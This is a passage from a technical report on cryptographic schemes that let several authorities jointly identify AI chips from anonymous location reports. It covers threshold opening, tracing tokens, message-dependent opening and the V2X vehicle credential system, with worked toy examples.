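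This protocol, due to Torben Pedersen, has a flaw that affects the 5-of-7 example. An opener who publishes last can look at the others' constants, pick a final public key whose secret it already knows, and publish the constant that makes the product equal that key. It does not know the secret behind that constant, so it cannot calculate honest shares of it, but it can invent shares that pass the checks if fewer than $t$ honest openers are checking. Benaloh and colleagues describe this attack for a 3-of-3 scheme and explain that it generalises. In the 5-of-7 example, three corrupt openers leave only four honest ones, so the three could obtain the entire opening key despite being two short of a quorum, and the public record would look normal.

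The repair takes little extra work. Each opener also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secrets behind its published values, as the voting toolkit ElectionGuard requires. Belenios, another voting system, instead requires a proof about each holder's final share, and Benaloh and colleagues prove that this works for any threshold. They also found that the problem had been overlooked in a paper on which Belenios relied for its security.

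The openers then have to confirm that the chips use the public key that the openers generated. If the manufacturer's firmware contained a different public key and the verifiers accepted it, the chips would encrypt their identities to whoever held the matching private key. Each opener should compare the published group key with its own record. The openers can also detect a substituted key by trying to open a test chip's report.

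### Opening a report without rebuilding the key

If the openers pooled their shares to open the first report, whoever combined them would know the key from then on. Threshold decryption avoids this because each opener applies its share to the report being opened and sends only the result.

The toy key works with ElGamal encryption, a simpler relative of the 2004 scheme's cipher that has one secret in place of two. A chip with identity 16 picks the random number 5 and sends

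$$(2^5,\; 16 \cdot 13^5) = (9, 18)$$

Someone who knew the whole key would compute the mask $9^7 = 4$ and divide 18 by it. Instead, opener 1 computes $9^{10} = 18$ and opener 3 computes $9^5 = 8$. They send these two partial decryptions to a combiner, which applies the weights 7 and 5 as exponents:

$$18^7 \cdot 8^5 = 6 \cdot 16 = 4$$

This is the mask, because the exponents add up to $10 \cdot 7 + 5 \cdot 5 = 95$, which is 7 again modulo 11. Dividing 18 by 4 modulo 23 gives 16, since $4 \cdot 16 = 64$ leaves remainder 18. Anyone can act as the combiner, because the role requires no secrets. With numbers of realistic size, the partial decryptions do not reveal the shares, and they are useless for any other report.

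A dishonest opener could make the result wrong, and the last opener to respond could choose its answer so that the result identifies any chip it wants. For example, if opener 3 waited for opener 1's answer and then sent 9 instead of 8, the mask would come out as 2 and the identity as 9, which may be somebody else's chip.

Each partial decryption therefore comes with a proof. Anyone can calculate $2^{10} = 12$, the public counterpart of opener 1's share, from the values published during key generation. Opener 1 must show that the same exponent that turns 2 into 12 also turns 9 into 18. It picks $r = 4$ and sends $2^4 = 16$ and $9^4 = 6$. If the challenge is 3, it answers $4 + 3 \cdot 10 = 34$, which reduces to 1. The two checks are $2^1 = 16 \cdot 12^3$ and $9^1 = 6 \cdot 18^3$, and both hold. An opener who used a different exponent for the report would fail one of them. A hash can supply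 the challenge, as in the chips' signatures.

These proofs also go to the judge. The single opener in the 2004 scheme could prove that it knew $k_1$ and $k_2$, but now nobody knows them, so the judge instead checks the five partial proofs and repeats the combiner's multiplication.

The 2004 scheme needs little change beyond having opener $i$ hold a share of each secret, $k_{1,i}$ and $k_{2,i}$, and send the single element $T_1^{k_{1,i}} \cdot T_2^{k_{2,i}}$. Chips sign and verifiers check signatures as before.

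### Published schemes for group signatures

*Short Group Signatures with Distributed Traceability* (Blömer, Löken and Juhnke, 2015) is the closest match to the running example. According to *Fully Distributed Group Signatures* (Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn), it replaces the opener in the 2004 scheme with a threshold protocol but keeps a single issuer.

Ghadafi, in *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures*, requires all $n$ openers to take part, though a threshold version follows easily. The openers never need to talk to each other. Each one computes its answer alone, and anyone can check the answer with a pairing and no extra proof. If an opener has published $g_2^{k_i}$ and sends $T^{k_i}$, the check is

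$$e(T^{k_i}, g_2) = e(T, g_2^{k_i})$$

Plain ElGamal would be unsafe if such values were public, because anyone could use the same method to test whether a report contained a particular chip's identity. Ghadafi's cipher resists this, and its ciphertexts are 1,280 bits (160 bytes) long. Anonymity holds even if all but one of the openers are corrupt. The weak point is setup, where the model has a trusted third party generate all the keys. Governments that distrust one another would need distributed key generation instead.

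Splitting only the opener's job among several servers does not restrain a corrupt issuer. Gennaro and colleagues also split the issuer's job and find this much harder. The issuer has to compute $A = g_1^{1/(\gamma+x)}$, and although the servers can easily add numbers they hold in shares, they cannot divide by one directly. Instead, they generate a shared random number $\rho$, then jointly compute and reveal the product $(\gamma+x)\rho$, which looks random and so does not reveal $\gamma$. They then raise $g_1$ to the shared $\rho$ and divide the exponent by the revealed product, which leaves $1/(\gamma+x)$. A single misbehaving server can stop the protocol and so could delay a chip's admission, but it cannot forge a credential. Splitting the 2004 scheme's opening key without a dealer also requires dividing by a shared number, because both secrets must lead to the same public element $h$, but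 the openers would have to do this only once.

*Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures* (Camenisch, Drijvers and colleagues, 2020) also divides both issuing and opening among several authorities, and the two thresholds can differ. A licensing body could require three of four issuers to admit a chip and five of seven openers to unmask one. A simpler variant requires every issuer to take part in admitting a chip but keeps the threshold for opening. The signatures contain two group elements and three exponents. On the BLS12-381 curve, each signature takes 192 bytes, compared with 336 for the 2004 scheme, which would save the example fleet about 126 gigabytes a year.

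The shorter signature probably makes opening slower. If a report contains an encrypted identity, the work of opening it hardly depends on the number of chips. Each opener does a few exponentiations, and someone looks up the result in the registry. But the credential in Camenisch and colleagues' scheme is two group elements, so a signature of only two elements has no room for an encrypted identity. The openers would presumably have to test the signature against the registered chips one at a time. If each chip takes one pairing of about a millisecond, an opener would need less than two minutes on one processor core to search 100,000 chips and nearly three hours to search 10 million.

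Taking 100 seconds to open each report is tolerable for a few investigations a month, and it would slow down mass surveillance. At a millisecond per decryption, a corrupt quorum could open a year of encrypted identities in about ten days on a single core. At 100 seconds each, the same job would take nearly 2,800 core-years. A government with a data centre could still do that, so slow opening would hinder abuse but not prevent it.

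### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold makes secret openings harder and legitimate ones less reliable. *How to Share a Secret* already described this as a choice between how large a majority can act and how large a minority can block. If each opener is corrupt with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that a quorum is corrupt is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

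The same formula gives the probability that enough openers are available, if $p$ is the chance that each one can respond. With a 0.1 chance of corruption and a 0.9 chance of being available, the results are:

| Threshold | Quorum is corrupt | Quorum is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.729 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.991 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0027 | 0.997 |
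| 5 of 7 | 0.00018 | 0.974 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.478 |

The 5-of-7 arrangement is about as available as 2-of-3, and corrupt openers are about 150 times less likely to form a quorum. Requiring every opener to take part is a poor choice at any size, because even with three openers, opening would fail more than a quarter of the time.

The inputs are invented, because nobody has measured how often a regulator or a court in this position would be corrupt, and the rate would depend on what the reports were worth. The comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure.

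### The election that could not be decrypted

If decryption requires every key holder, one lost key can prevent it. This happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers. Its members voted for three directors and four officers from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025), using an online voting system called Helios. The three members of the election committee each held a key, and decrypting the result required all three. One member, Moti Yung, lost his key. In a statement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it could not obtain the result.

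The association immediately started a new election, according to heise online's *WTF*. It lowered the threshold to two of three and promised a fixed procedure for handling keys, and Yung gave up his role as a key holder. The original rule was meant to prevent any two committee members from reading the votes, which the new threshold allows. Commenters on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed this out, and one suggested a 3-of-5 threshold, which would still prevent two members from reading the votes and would allow decryption even if two keys were lost.

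Losing the quorum would do more damage in chip reporting than in an election, where members can vote again, because chips cannot refile last year's reports. New openers could generate a new key for future reports, but everything encrypted under the old key could no longer be opened, including the evidence in any unfinished investigation.

Backups reduce this danger but bring back some of the earlier one. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees (the term for key holders in election systems) sitting around a table, each giving a copy of their key to the neighbour on the left. Any two trustees then have all three keys, which creates a 2-of-3 threshold with no extra mathematics. They also warn that if a volunteer trustee loses a key, the public will blame the organiser and the technology supplier, which gives both a reason to secretly keep copies of every key. The agency or company running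 an AI chip scheme would have the same reason.

### When openers fail together

The table assumes that openers are corrupted independently, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If five of the seven openers are in one country, a single secret court order could compel a quorum. If the chance of such an order is 0.1, the arrangement is no safer than a single opener.

Smaller overlaps matter too. Suppose three of the seven buy their equipment from the same supplier, so that all three are corrupt together with the same 0.1 probability as before, and otherwise all honest. An attacker who controls the supplier then needs only two of the other four. The probability of a corrupt quorum rises almost thirtyfold, from 0.00018 to about 0.0052. If the same three also go offline together, availability falls from 0.974 to about 0.897. Even a 1 per cent chance of an event that corrupts all seven,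 such as a poisoned software update, would push the total probability of a corrupt quorum above 0.01, and adding more openers who run the same software would not bring it below that level.

Experience with elections suggests that such overlaps are normal. Benaloh and colleagues looked at several real deployments and found that trustees typically run identical software supplied by someone else. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens acted as trustees on devices with the software already installed. The election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Although the cryptography was a proper threshold scheme, one office had physical custody of everything. Swiss Post has separated its machines more, holding four keys on four components that run different operating systems, so that one software flaw is less likely to expose them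 all. But all four are still under Swiss Post's authority, so the variety offers limited protection against an order from its leadership.

Openers can also lose their independence through inattention. Benaloh and colleagues describe election trustees who press the buttons they are told to press. Similarly, a coordinator could tell seven busy openers that a request concerns a chip in a forbidden country, but attach a competitor's report. To prevent this, each opener needs the complete signed report, and its own software should check the signature and read the stated location before computing anything. Each opener should also choose where it gets that software. Benaloh and colleagues know of no election in which trustees have done this.

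### Requiring a quorum from each of two blocs

With a single threshold, any large enough group of openers can open a report, though its members may all be allies. Nested sharing requires consent from separate blocs. The key $k$ is split into two parts, $k_A$ and $k_B$, that sum to $k$, and each bloc shares its part among its members with its own threshold. In the toy case, $7 = 3 + 4$, so bloc A shares 3 and bloc B shares 4. For the report above, bloc A computes $9^3 = 16$ and bloc B computes $9^4 = 6$, and the product of these values is again the mask, 4. If each bloc generates its part of the key separately and proves that it knows that part, neither has to trust the other's procedure.

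Suppose there are two blocs of five openers, and opening needs three from each. If all ten are independent, the probability of corrupt quorums in both blocs is about 0.00007, and the probability that both have enough openers available is 0.983. An ordinary 6-of-10 threshold needs the same number of people, and its corresponding probabilities are about 0.00015 and 0.998, so the difference is modest. It becomes large if one whole bloc is corrupt. The chance that the five corrupt openers find enough accomplices in the other bloc is 0.41 under 6-of-10, where they need just one, and 0.0086 under the two-bloc rule, where they need three.

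Switzerland's voting system is close to a working example of nested sharing. Swiss Post generates some of the keys, the cantons that run the elections generate the others, and decryption needs all of them. For AI chips, the blocs might be the countries that control exports and the countries that host the data centres. Each bloc would have a veto. If three of the five openers in one bloc refused as a matter of policy, there would be no openings, however strong the evidence. That veto might lead an exporting country to reject nested sharing and a host country to insist on it.

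The quorum could also depend on the case. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for signatures that several people make together. A tracer can find out who signed only if a group of "notaries" agrees, and the number of notaries varies. Freezing a company's assets, for example, might need the police and the finance department. But the signers choose the notaries when they sign. With AI chips, that choice would be made before anyone knew what a report might be evidence of, and an operator who had tampered with the chip's software could choose the most reluctant notaries. A chip scheme would need a fixed rule for choosing notaries and a proof in each signature that the chip had followed it.

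A separate authority could also limit which reports the openers can open, based on what the reports say. Ghadafi mentions a proposal by Sakai and colleagues in which an "admitter" specifies the messages whose signatures the opener can trace. An admitter for chip reports could approve only those that state a forbidden location. Even if every opener were corrupt, they could not open the other reports without the admitter's help.

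### Refreshing the shares

An opening key might stay in use for many years, which gives a thief time to steal its shares one by one. Refreshing the shares makes the old ones useless without changing the key. To do this, the openers jointly generate a random line through the origin, and each adds the line's value at their own point to their share.

If the line in the toy case is $4z$, the combined line is $7 + 7z$, and the shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6. The key is still 7, so the chips need no update and the openers can still open old reports. A thief who stole opener 1's old share and opener 3's new one would compute $7 \cdot 10 + 5 \cdot 6 = 100$, which leaves remainder 1 instead of the correct key, 7.

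The thief now has to collect five shares between two refreshes. If each opener has a 10% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, the chance that five or more shares are stolen that year is about 1 in 5,700. With a refresh every three months, the chance that five thefts fall in the same quarter is about 1 in a million. This assumes the thefts are independent and the thief has to break in again after each refresh.

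The same procedure can replace an opener, such as a dismissed official or a state that leaves the arrangement. The remaining openers refresh their shares without that opener, whose share then stops working, and they can create a new share for a successor. But refreshing works only if the openers delete their old shares. Any five who keep their shares from the same period can still open everything, even if some of them have since left.

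### What a corrupt quorum can do

Five corrupt openers can open any report without anyone else finding out. They need only a copy of the report and a private place to combine their answers. The chip takes no part, and the report doesn't change. The proofs of correct decryption don't expose secret openings, because the openers produce them only when they want to convince someone. Benaloh and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would notice extra decryptions in elections, where the number of ballots is known in advance. With 2.4 million reports a day and no fixed number of investigations, extra openings would be even harder to notice.

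The five can also combine their shares once, recover the whole key, and give it to an intelligence service, which could then open past and future reports without them. Refreshing the shares would not stop this, because the key stays the same. The other openers would have to generate a new key and install its public half in every chip, and they would have no reason to do so unless they learned of the theft. Even a new key would not protect old reports from anyone who had the stolen key and copies of those reports.

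A corrupt quorum could not frame a chip if only that chip holds its signing secret. But the threshold protects operators from exposure only while too few openers are corrupt to form a quorum. Detecting when this protection has failed requires a record of openings that the openers cannot avoid creating.

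## Naming the chip behind one report, or finding every report it made

Opening identifies the chip that made a given report, while tracing finds every report a given chip made. With an ordinary group signature, the openers can trace a suspect chip only by opening every report in the archive and keeping the ones that match, which also identifies the chips behind all the other reports.

### Why investigators may want both powers

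Suppose a report places a chip in a forbidden location. Five openers name the chip, and the registry leads to a cloud company that says it sold the chip months ago. Opening that report shows only where the chip was during one hour. To test the company's claim, investigators need the chip's earlier reports, which would show when it last ran in the company's data centre, how long it was silent and which countries it passed through. If police instead seize a chip in a raid, they may be able to identify it from the hardware, and then they need to trace its reports but don't need to open one.

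Opening a single report reveals little, but an official can do it without suspecting any particular chip, and a curious one could open reports at random to see whose they are. Tracing finds every report made by a chip already under suspicion, so it reveals much more about that chip. It also reveals a good deal about the thousands of other chips in the same cluster, because they usually move and work together.

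### How a tracing token works

*Traceable Signatures* (Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, 2004) proposed a group signature scheme in which an authority can open a single signature, agents can find all the signatures of one member, and a member can claim a signature by proving that it signed.

For tracing, each chip's membership credential includes a secret number $x$, which doubles as its tracing token. For each report, the chip picks a new random number $r$ and includes two values:

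$$S_1 = g^r, \qquad S_2 = S_1^{\,x}$$

Anyone who has the token $x$ can check whether $S_1^x = S_2$. The published scheme computes modulo a product of two large secret primes, but the test works the same way with the small numbers used earlier, modulo 23 with $g = 2$. A chip with token 7 picks $r = 5$ and sends $(9, 4)$. Later it picks $r = 3$ and sends $(8, 12)$. Another chip, with token 4, sends $(4, 3)$. Someone with token 7 computes $9^7 = 4$ and $8^7 = 12$, which both match, and $4^7 = 8$, which does not match 3. With numbers of realistic size, people without the token cannot practically tell that the first two pairs came from the same chip.

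The chip also has to prove in zero knowledge that it used the $x$ from its credential. Otherwise, a smuggler's chip could use a different number each time, and no token would ever match.

In this scheme, the group manager both admits members and opens signatures. The manager releases the token to agents, who scan separate parts of the archive in parallel. When a report doesn't match, an agent learns only that the suspect chip did not make it. The agents can't sign as the suspect chip, because signing also requires a second secret, $x'$, which even the group manager never learns.

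The second secret would matter if someone added tracing to the scheme of Boneh and colleagues. In the basic version, a credential is just the pair $(A, x)$. Opening reveals $A$ and the token reveals $x$, so an agent who had both could forge the chip's reports. A designer would have to start from the extended version, in which the chip has its own secret $y$. This would increase the signature size from 336 bytes to 464 on the BLS12-381 curve. Someone would also have to prove the combination secure.

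If the pairing accepts two elements from the same group, anyone can link two reports without a token by checking whether $e(S_1, S_2') = e(S_2, S_1')$. BLS12-381 doesn't allow this check, because its pairing needs one element from each of two groups and these four elements are all in the same group. Libert and Yung, in *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, use a pairing that would allow it, so they replace the pair with three values and a more complex test. Unlike the original proof, their security proof doesn't treat a hash function as perfectly random, but each signature contains 83 group elements and takes about 2.6 kilobytes.

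Agents should also check that they have the right token. If the group manager gave them a competitor's token, by mistake or on purpose, they would trace the wrong company. When the case began with an opened report, they can test the token on that report first, since the right token must match it.

### Claiming a report

With an ordinary group signature, a chip could prove that it made a report by revealing the random numbers it used, but it would have to store them for every report. Kiayias and colleagues avoid this by including a second pair of values in each signature, built like the first but with $x'$ as the exponent. The chip claims a report by proving that it knows $x'$, and its other reports stay anonymous.

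An operator could use claims to show an auditor, for example, that 500 chips were in a licensed data centre on a certain day. Each chip can claim one report from that day and reveal nothing about the rest of the year. This works only while the operator still has the chips, because $x'$ never leaves them.

A smuggler might try to copy another operator's claim and use it as an alibi. Libert and Yung prevent this by tying each claim to the claimant's long-term public key, so a copy fails under anyone else's name. Denying a report can also be useful, and Quispe and colleagues describe a tag system that lets users compute their own tracing token and then prove or deny that a tag is theirs.

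Claiming is formally voluntary, but a government could order an operator to claim every report its chips have made. Without the claiming function, the operator could truthfully answer that it cannot comply.

### Searching 90 days of reports

In the example of 100,000 chips that each report every hour, the chips make 216 million reports in 90 days, and 2,160 of those come from the suspect chip. Opening all 216 million reports to find them would also reveal which chips made the other 215,997,840.

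The openers could also hold the token in shares, as they hold the opening key, and test reports jointly without reconstructing the token, though Kiayias and colleagues do not describe this option. Each opener raises $S_1$ to its own share, and the combiner merges the results as in threshold decryption and compares the combined value with $S_2$.

The times below are for one processor core. They assume one millisecond per opening and a fifth of a millisecond per token test, or three times as long when an opener must prove that it computed its part correctly.

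| | Open every report | Hand out a token | Test jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 2.5 days for each of five openers | 12 hours in total | 1.5 days for each of five openers |
| What the search reveals | The chip behind each of 216 million reports | The suspect's 2,160 reports | The suspect's 2,160 reports |
| Who could search again later | Any five openers together | Anyone with the token | Any five openers together |

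Kiayias and colleagues argued for tokens partly because opening everything would overburden the group manager. That argument is much weaker at this scale, since 2.5 days on one core is a trivial amount of computing for a government. Their privacy argument still holds. Tokens are also practical if several countries keep the archives of their own data centres and refuse to export them, because an agent in each country can run the test locally and send back only the matches.

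Libert and Yung describe a faster method, due to Chow, in which the token lets its holder recompute the tag on each of the suspect's signatures. An investigator could calculate 2,160 tags and look them up in an index without testing the other reports. However, anonymity holds only if an attacker sees no more than a fixed number of signatures from each member. That limit might be acceptable for chips on an hourly schedule, since each would make only 43,800 reports in five years.

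### What a token gives away

A token matches every past and future report the chip makes under its current credential. Even if the warrant covers only 90 days, an agent with five years of reports can search all of them. If the investigation clears the operator, nobody can verify that the agents have deleted the token. The issuer can protect later reports by giving the chip a new credential, but anyone who kept the token and the old reports can still match them.

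Kiayias and colleagues prove that a chip stays anonymous even if an attacker has other chips' tokens, but not if the attacker has that chip's token. The scheme of Boneh and colleagues protects old reports against stolen signing keys. Adding tracing to it would therefore remove this protection, even for chips that nobody ever investigates.

Who stores the tokens therefore matters as much as who holds the opening key. In the original scheme, the group manager picks each $x$ and keeps it in a private database of joining records. If the issuer kept such a database in the example with seven openers, it could trace any chip without asking them, and so could anyone who stole a copy. With all 100,000 tokens, either could sort the whole 90-day archive by chip, which would take about 68 years on one core, or 2.5 days on 10,000 cores, by trying tokens one by one. To prevent this, each chip could generate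 $x$ itself when it joins and send each opener one share, with proofs that the shares match its credential.

Kiayias and colleagues also suggest revoking a member by publishing a token, so that verifiers can reject every signature that matches it. But if thieves took a chip in its seventh month of service, publishing its token would also expose the lawful owner's reports from the first six months to everyone.

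### Tokens for one week

Authorities can limit the damage by releasing tokens that work only for a set period. The simplest way is to give each chip 52 credentials a year, one per week, each with its own $x$. Investigators would then receive 13 tokens for a 90-day search, and these would not match reports from other weeks. The issuer would have to produce 5.2 million credentials a year for the example fleet.

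A pairing can do the same with one credential. Let $H(j)$ be a hash of the week number $j$ that is itself a group element. In that week, the chip includes $g_2^r$ and $e(H(j), g_2)^{xr}$ in each report. The weekly token is $H(j)^x$, and the test is

$$e\left(H(j)^x,\; g_2^r\right) = e(H(j), g_2)^{xr}$$

Nobody knows a practical way to compute $x$ or another week's token from one week's token. Openers who each hold a share of $x$ can produce the token together, each raising $H(j)$ to its own share. But each test now requires a pairing, so a search covering 90 days takes about 2.5 days on one core instead of 12 hours. The two values also add 672 bytes to each report, compared with 96 for the basic pair.

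Weekly tokens let investigators search a closed period in the past, whereas the hash chains in vehicle credential systems link everything from a chosen date onwards. Shorter periods give finer control, but the limit is meaningless if a court routinely approves a year's worth of tokens at once.

### Approving a class of reports

Investigators often have a suspicious kind of report but no suspect chip. They could then use message-dependent opening, which Sakai and colleagues proposed in 2012. It adds a second authority, the admitter, who issues a token for a message. The token lets the opener open every signature on that message, but no others. The admitter cannot identify anyone alone.

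*Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car park where drivers sign the date as they enter. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter issues a token for that date, and the opener identifies everyone who entered that day. The paper also describes a framework by Arai and colleagues in which the admitter looks for anomalies in anonymous data and approves only the suspicious entries for opening. Chip verifiers would do something close to this.

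The method relies on identity-based encryption, in which a sender can encrypt to any piece of text, such as an email address, and a central authority can compute the matching decryption key later. Here the text is a label $L$ and the authority is the admitter, who has a secret number $s$ and publishes $g_2^s$. The chip picks a random $r$, sends $g_2^r$ and hides its identity behind the mask $e(H(L), g_2^s)^r$. The admitter's token is $H(L)^s$, from which the opener can compute the same mask:

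$$e\left(H(L)^s,\; g_2^r\right) = e\left(H(L),\; g_2^s\right)^r$$

Libert and Joye explain in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* that a second layer of encryption, under the opener's key, keeps the admitter from reading identities. The admitter's token resembles the weekly tracing token, but it covers one label across all chips rather than all reports from one chip.

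Suppose 40 smuggled chips spend ten days in a forbidden country and file 9,600 reports. If the label is the country and the date, the admitter issues ten tokens and the opener can open all 9,600 reports without further help. With threshold opening alone, five openers would have to cooperate 9,600 times. The chips could still sign the full report and use the label only for encryption, and verifiers could check that the label matches the stated location and time.

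Most of the design depends on the choice of label. An attestation report contains a random number from the verifier, so if the label were the whole report, every label would be unique and each token would open only one report. The admitter would still have a veto, but would have to approve reports one at a time. If the label were only the country, one token would open every report sent from there, including those from before the ban.

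Labels made of a country and a date are predictable, so the admitter can prepare tokens in advance. For ten forbidden countries, a year's supply is 3,650 tokens, one per country per day. Emura and colleagues point out that an admitter with no more messages to approve can erase its secret. After that, no court or thief could get a token for a permitted country from it, but adding an eleventh forbidden country would require giving the chips a new public key. Predictable labels would also let a dishonest admitter issue a year of tokens for a permitted country before any chip there had filed a report.

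Newer work makes the admitter easier to check. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening Directly Imply Timed-Release Encryption* (Imura and Emura, 2025) proves that even someone with the opener's key cannot forge a token. *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Watanabe and Emura, 2026) defines public verifiability, which lets anyone check that a token can open signatures on its message, and shows that three existing schemes meet the definition. If the admitter published its tokens, operators could see which countries and dates it had approved, but not whether it had secretly given the opener other tokens.

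Published schemes are not ready for groups that new chips keep joining over the years. Emura and colleagues assume that someone honest generates all the keys at the start, including the members' signing keys. If the manufacturer took that role, it could frame any chip. Their most compact scheme has signatures of about 455 bytes, but its security level is low by today's standards. Libert and Joye's scheme avoids idealised hash functions and allows unlimited tokens, but its signatures grow with the group, reaching 68 kilobytes for a million members. With 100,000 chips, each signature would take just under 60 kilobytes and the daily total would be about 144 gigabytes, compared with 0.8 gigabytes for the scheme of Boneh and colleagues.

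Libert and Joye suggest first using date tokens to identify the 40 chips in the forbidden country, then using tracing tokens to find where each had been before. If 30 of them had last reported from the same country on the same day, investigators would know where to look for the reseller.

But message-dependent opening can select reports only by their content. If an operator faked its location, its reports would be labeled with a permitted country. Even if outside evidence implicated one of those reports, the admitter could not allow it to be opened without exposing every chip that reported from that country on the same day. A scheme that used only this method would be weakest against the most capable smugglers.

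### A rule inside the signature

With both kinds of token, the authorities decide whose anonymity to lift after the member has signed. *Bifurcated Signatures* (Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) proposed settling whether a signature can be opened at the time of signing. A public rule $P$ takes the message, the signer's identity and, if needed, secret facts about the context. An authority can open the signature if $P = 0$, but if $P = 1$ nobody can, even with every authority's keys.

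The signer encrypts its identity multiplied by $1 - P$, where $P$ is 1 if the rule grants anonymity and 0 otherwise. The encrypted field therefore contains zero for an anonymous signature and the signer's identity for a traceable one. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signer applied the rule correctly, and outsiders cannot tell whether a signature is traceable. In accountable tracing signatures, by contrast, when a member joins, the authority decides whether it will be able to trace that member.

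For AI chips, the rule might be that only reports from forbidden countries contain an identity. Five corrupt openers then could not identify the chip behind a report that states a permitted location, because the report would contain no identity to decrypt. Because the rule can use secret facts, chips could also leave their location out of the readable part of the report. The openers would then decrypt every report but see identities only where the rule allowed it. For 2.4 million reports a day, this would take each opener about 40 minutes on one core.

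This is the strongest protection that any of these schemes offers to honest operators, but it is also the least practical. The most general version, which relies on lattice problems, is only a first demonstration that such signatures are possible, and Libert and colleagues list practical lattice constructions as an open problem. Versions based on pairings are more efficient but handle simpler rules. (Traceable signatures have a lattice version too, which Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*, designed to resist quantum computers.)

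The rule also has to be right before chips sign their reports. Signers know before they sign whether an authority could identify them, which Libert and colleagues consider an advantage because people can make an informed choice. A smuggler could use the same knowledge to hold back any report that would let an authority identify the chip. A chip that successfully faked its location would get the same permanent anonymity as honest chips. And if governments added a country to the forbidden list in June, the reports that chips had sent from there in May would contain no recoverable identity.

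## How vehicle credential systems split the power to link

Carmakers and governments have spent more than a decade on a similar problem, and some of their work is in use on roads. Their system keeps cars anonymous but can still expel a car that sends false data. It uses ordinary signatures. Several organisations each keep part of the records that connect a message to a car, and no authority holds an opening key.

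Cars with vehicle-to-everything (V2X) equipment broadcast up to ten safety messages a second, giving their time, position, speed and recent path. Other cars use these messages to warn their drivers of likely collisions. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design, known as SCMS. A consortium of carmakers developed it with the US Department of Transportation, which proposed in January 2017 to make the broadcasts compulsory.

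A risk assessment for the project concluded that the main danger was that drivers would switch off the equipment after too many false warnings. The system therefore has to remove cars that send bad data. It also has to stop people with radio receivers in two distant places from working out that the same car passed both.

### Twenty certificates a week

Each car receives at least 20 pseudonym certificates for every week. Each one shows that a public key belongs to an approved car, without showing which car. The car switches between certificates, perhaps every five minutes, and may reuse them within the week. An eavesdropper can link messages signed under the same certificate, but only within that week.

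An earlier trial gave each certificate its own five-minute slot, which required 105,120 certificates a year per car. Most went unused because people drive for only a small part of the day. The weekly batches need about 1,040 a year per car, so a system with 300 million vehicles would issue about 300 billion a year. With weekly batches, however, someone who extracts the keys from one car can pose as 20 cars at once, which is known as a Sybil attack.

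### What each authority knows

If one organisation issued all these certificates, it could follow every car. Brecht and colleagues divide the work so that no single body has enough information to do this.

| Authority | What it knows | What it cannot tell alone |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Each car's long-term enrolment certificate, and a hash of every request it sends on the car's behalf | Which pseudonym certificates the car received |
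| Pseudonym certificate authority | Every pseudonym certificate, and the hash of the request behind it | Which certificates belong to the same car |
| Each of two linkage authorities | Its own secret seeds and the values it computes from them | Which certificates contain those values |
| Misbehaviour authority | The suspicious messages that cars have reported | Whether two certificates belong to the same car |

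The car sends the registration authority a single public key, which the authorities turn into thousands. With the small numbers used earlier, a car with secret 7 sends $2^7 = 13$ modulo 23. The registration authority adds 3 to the hidden exponent by computing $13 \cdot 2^3 = 12$, and forwards 12 to the pseudonym certificate authority. That authority adds a random 5, which gives $12 \cdot 2^5 = 16$, and puts 16 in the certificate. The car can compute the matching secret as $7 + 3 + 5 = 15$, which reduces to 4 modulo 11.

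The registration authority delivers the certificate but can't read it, because the pseudonym certificate authority has encrypted it for the car. The registration authority also wouldn't recognise the number 16 if it later saw it on the road. The pseudonym certificate authority sees only individual requests, which the registration authority has shuffled with those of other cars. A relay replaces each car's network address with its own, so the registration authority doesn't learn where the car is.

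### How linkage values work

To expel a car, the system has to tell all the other cars to ignore its certificates. Listing three years of certificates separately would add 3,120 entries to the revocation list, the published list of certificates to reject. Linkage values reduce this to one entry per car.

For each car, each linkage authority picks a random seed $s_0$ and computes a new one every week by hashing the old one together with its own name:

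$$s_i = H(\text{name},\, s_{i-1})$$

It then computes a value for each of the week's certificates, $p_{i,j} = F(s_i, j)$, where $j$ is the certificate's number and $F$ is a scrambling function built from the standard AES cipher. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the two linkage authorities' values by exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and 0 wherever they match, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The result, called the linkage value, is 72 bits long in real certificates and appears there openly. Someone who knows only one of the two inputs learns nothing about the result, since the other input could make it any value.

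To revoke a car in week 30, the system publishes both of the car's seeds for that week. Every other car can then compute the linkage values for the rest of week 30, hash the seeds to get the seeds for week 31, and continue for as long as the certificates last. Computing the seeds for week 29 would require reversing the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The car's journeys before week 30 therefore stay unlinked, but journeys it made earlier in week 30 can be linked.

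This protects a car's past only from people who have just the published seeds. The two linkage authorities keep the initial seeds, and the registration authority's records show which two belong together. If all three cooperated, they could compute a car's linkage values for any week since it joined.

Brecht and colleagues expect every car to have room for at least 10,000 revocation entries, or about 400 kilobytes. Listing every certificate separately by an 8-byte identifier would take about 250 megabytes for the same 10,000 cars.

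### From a false message to a revocation

Suppose a car reports its position as three metres left of where it is, which sets off collision warnings in oncoming traffic. The other cars' software detects that the warnings were false. It saves the messages, encrypts a report for the misbehaviour authority and sends it through the relay and the registration authority. The registration authority shuffles reports to hide the routes of the cars that sent them.

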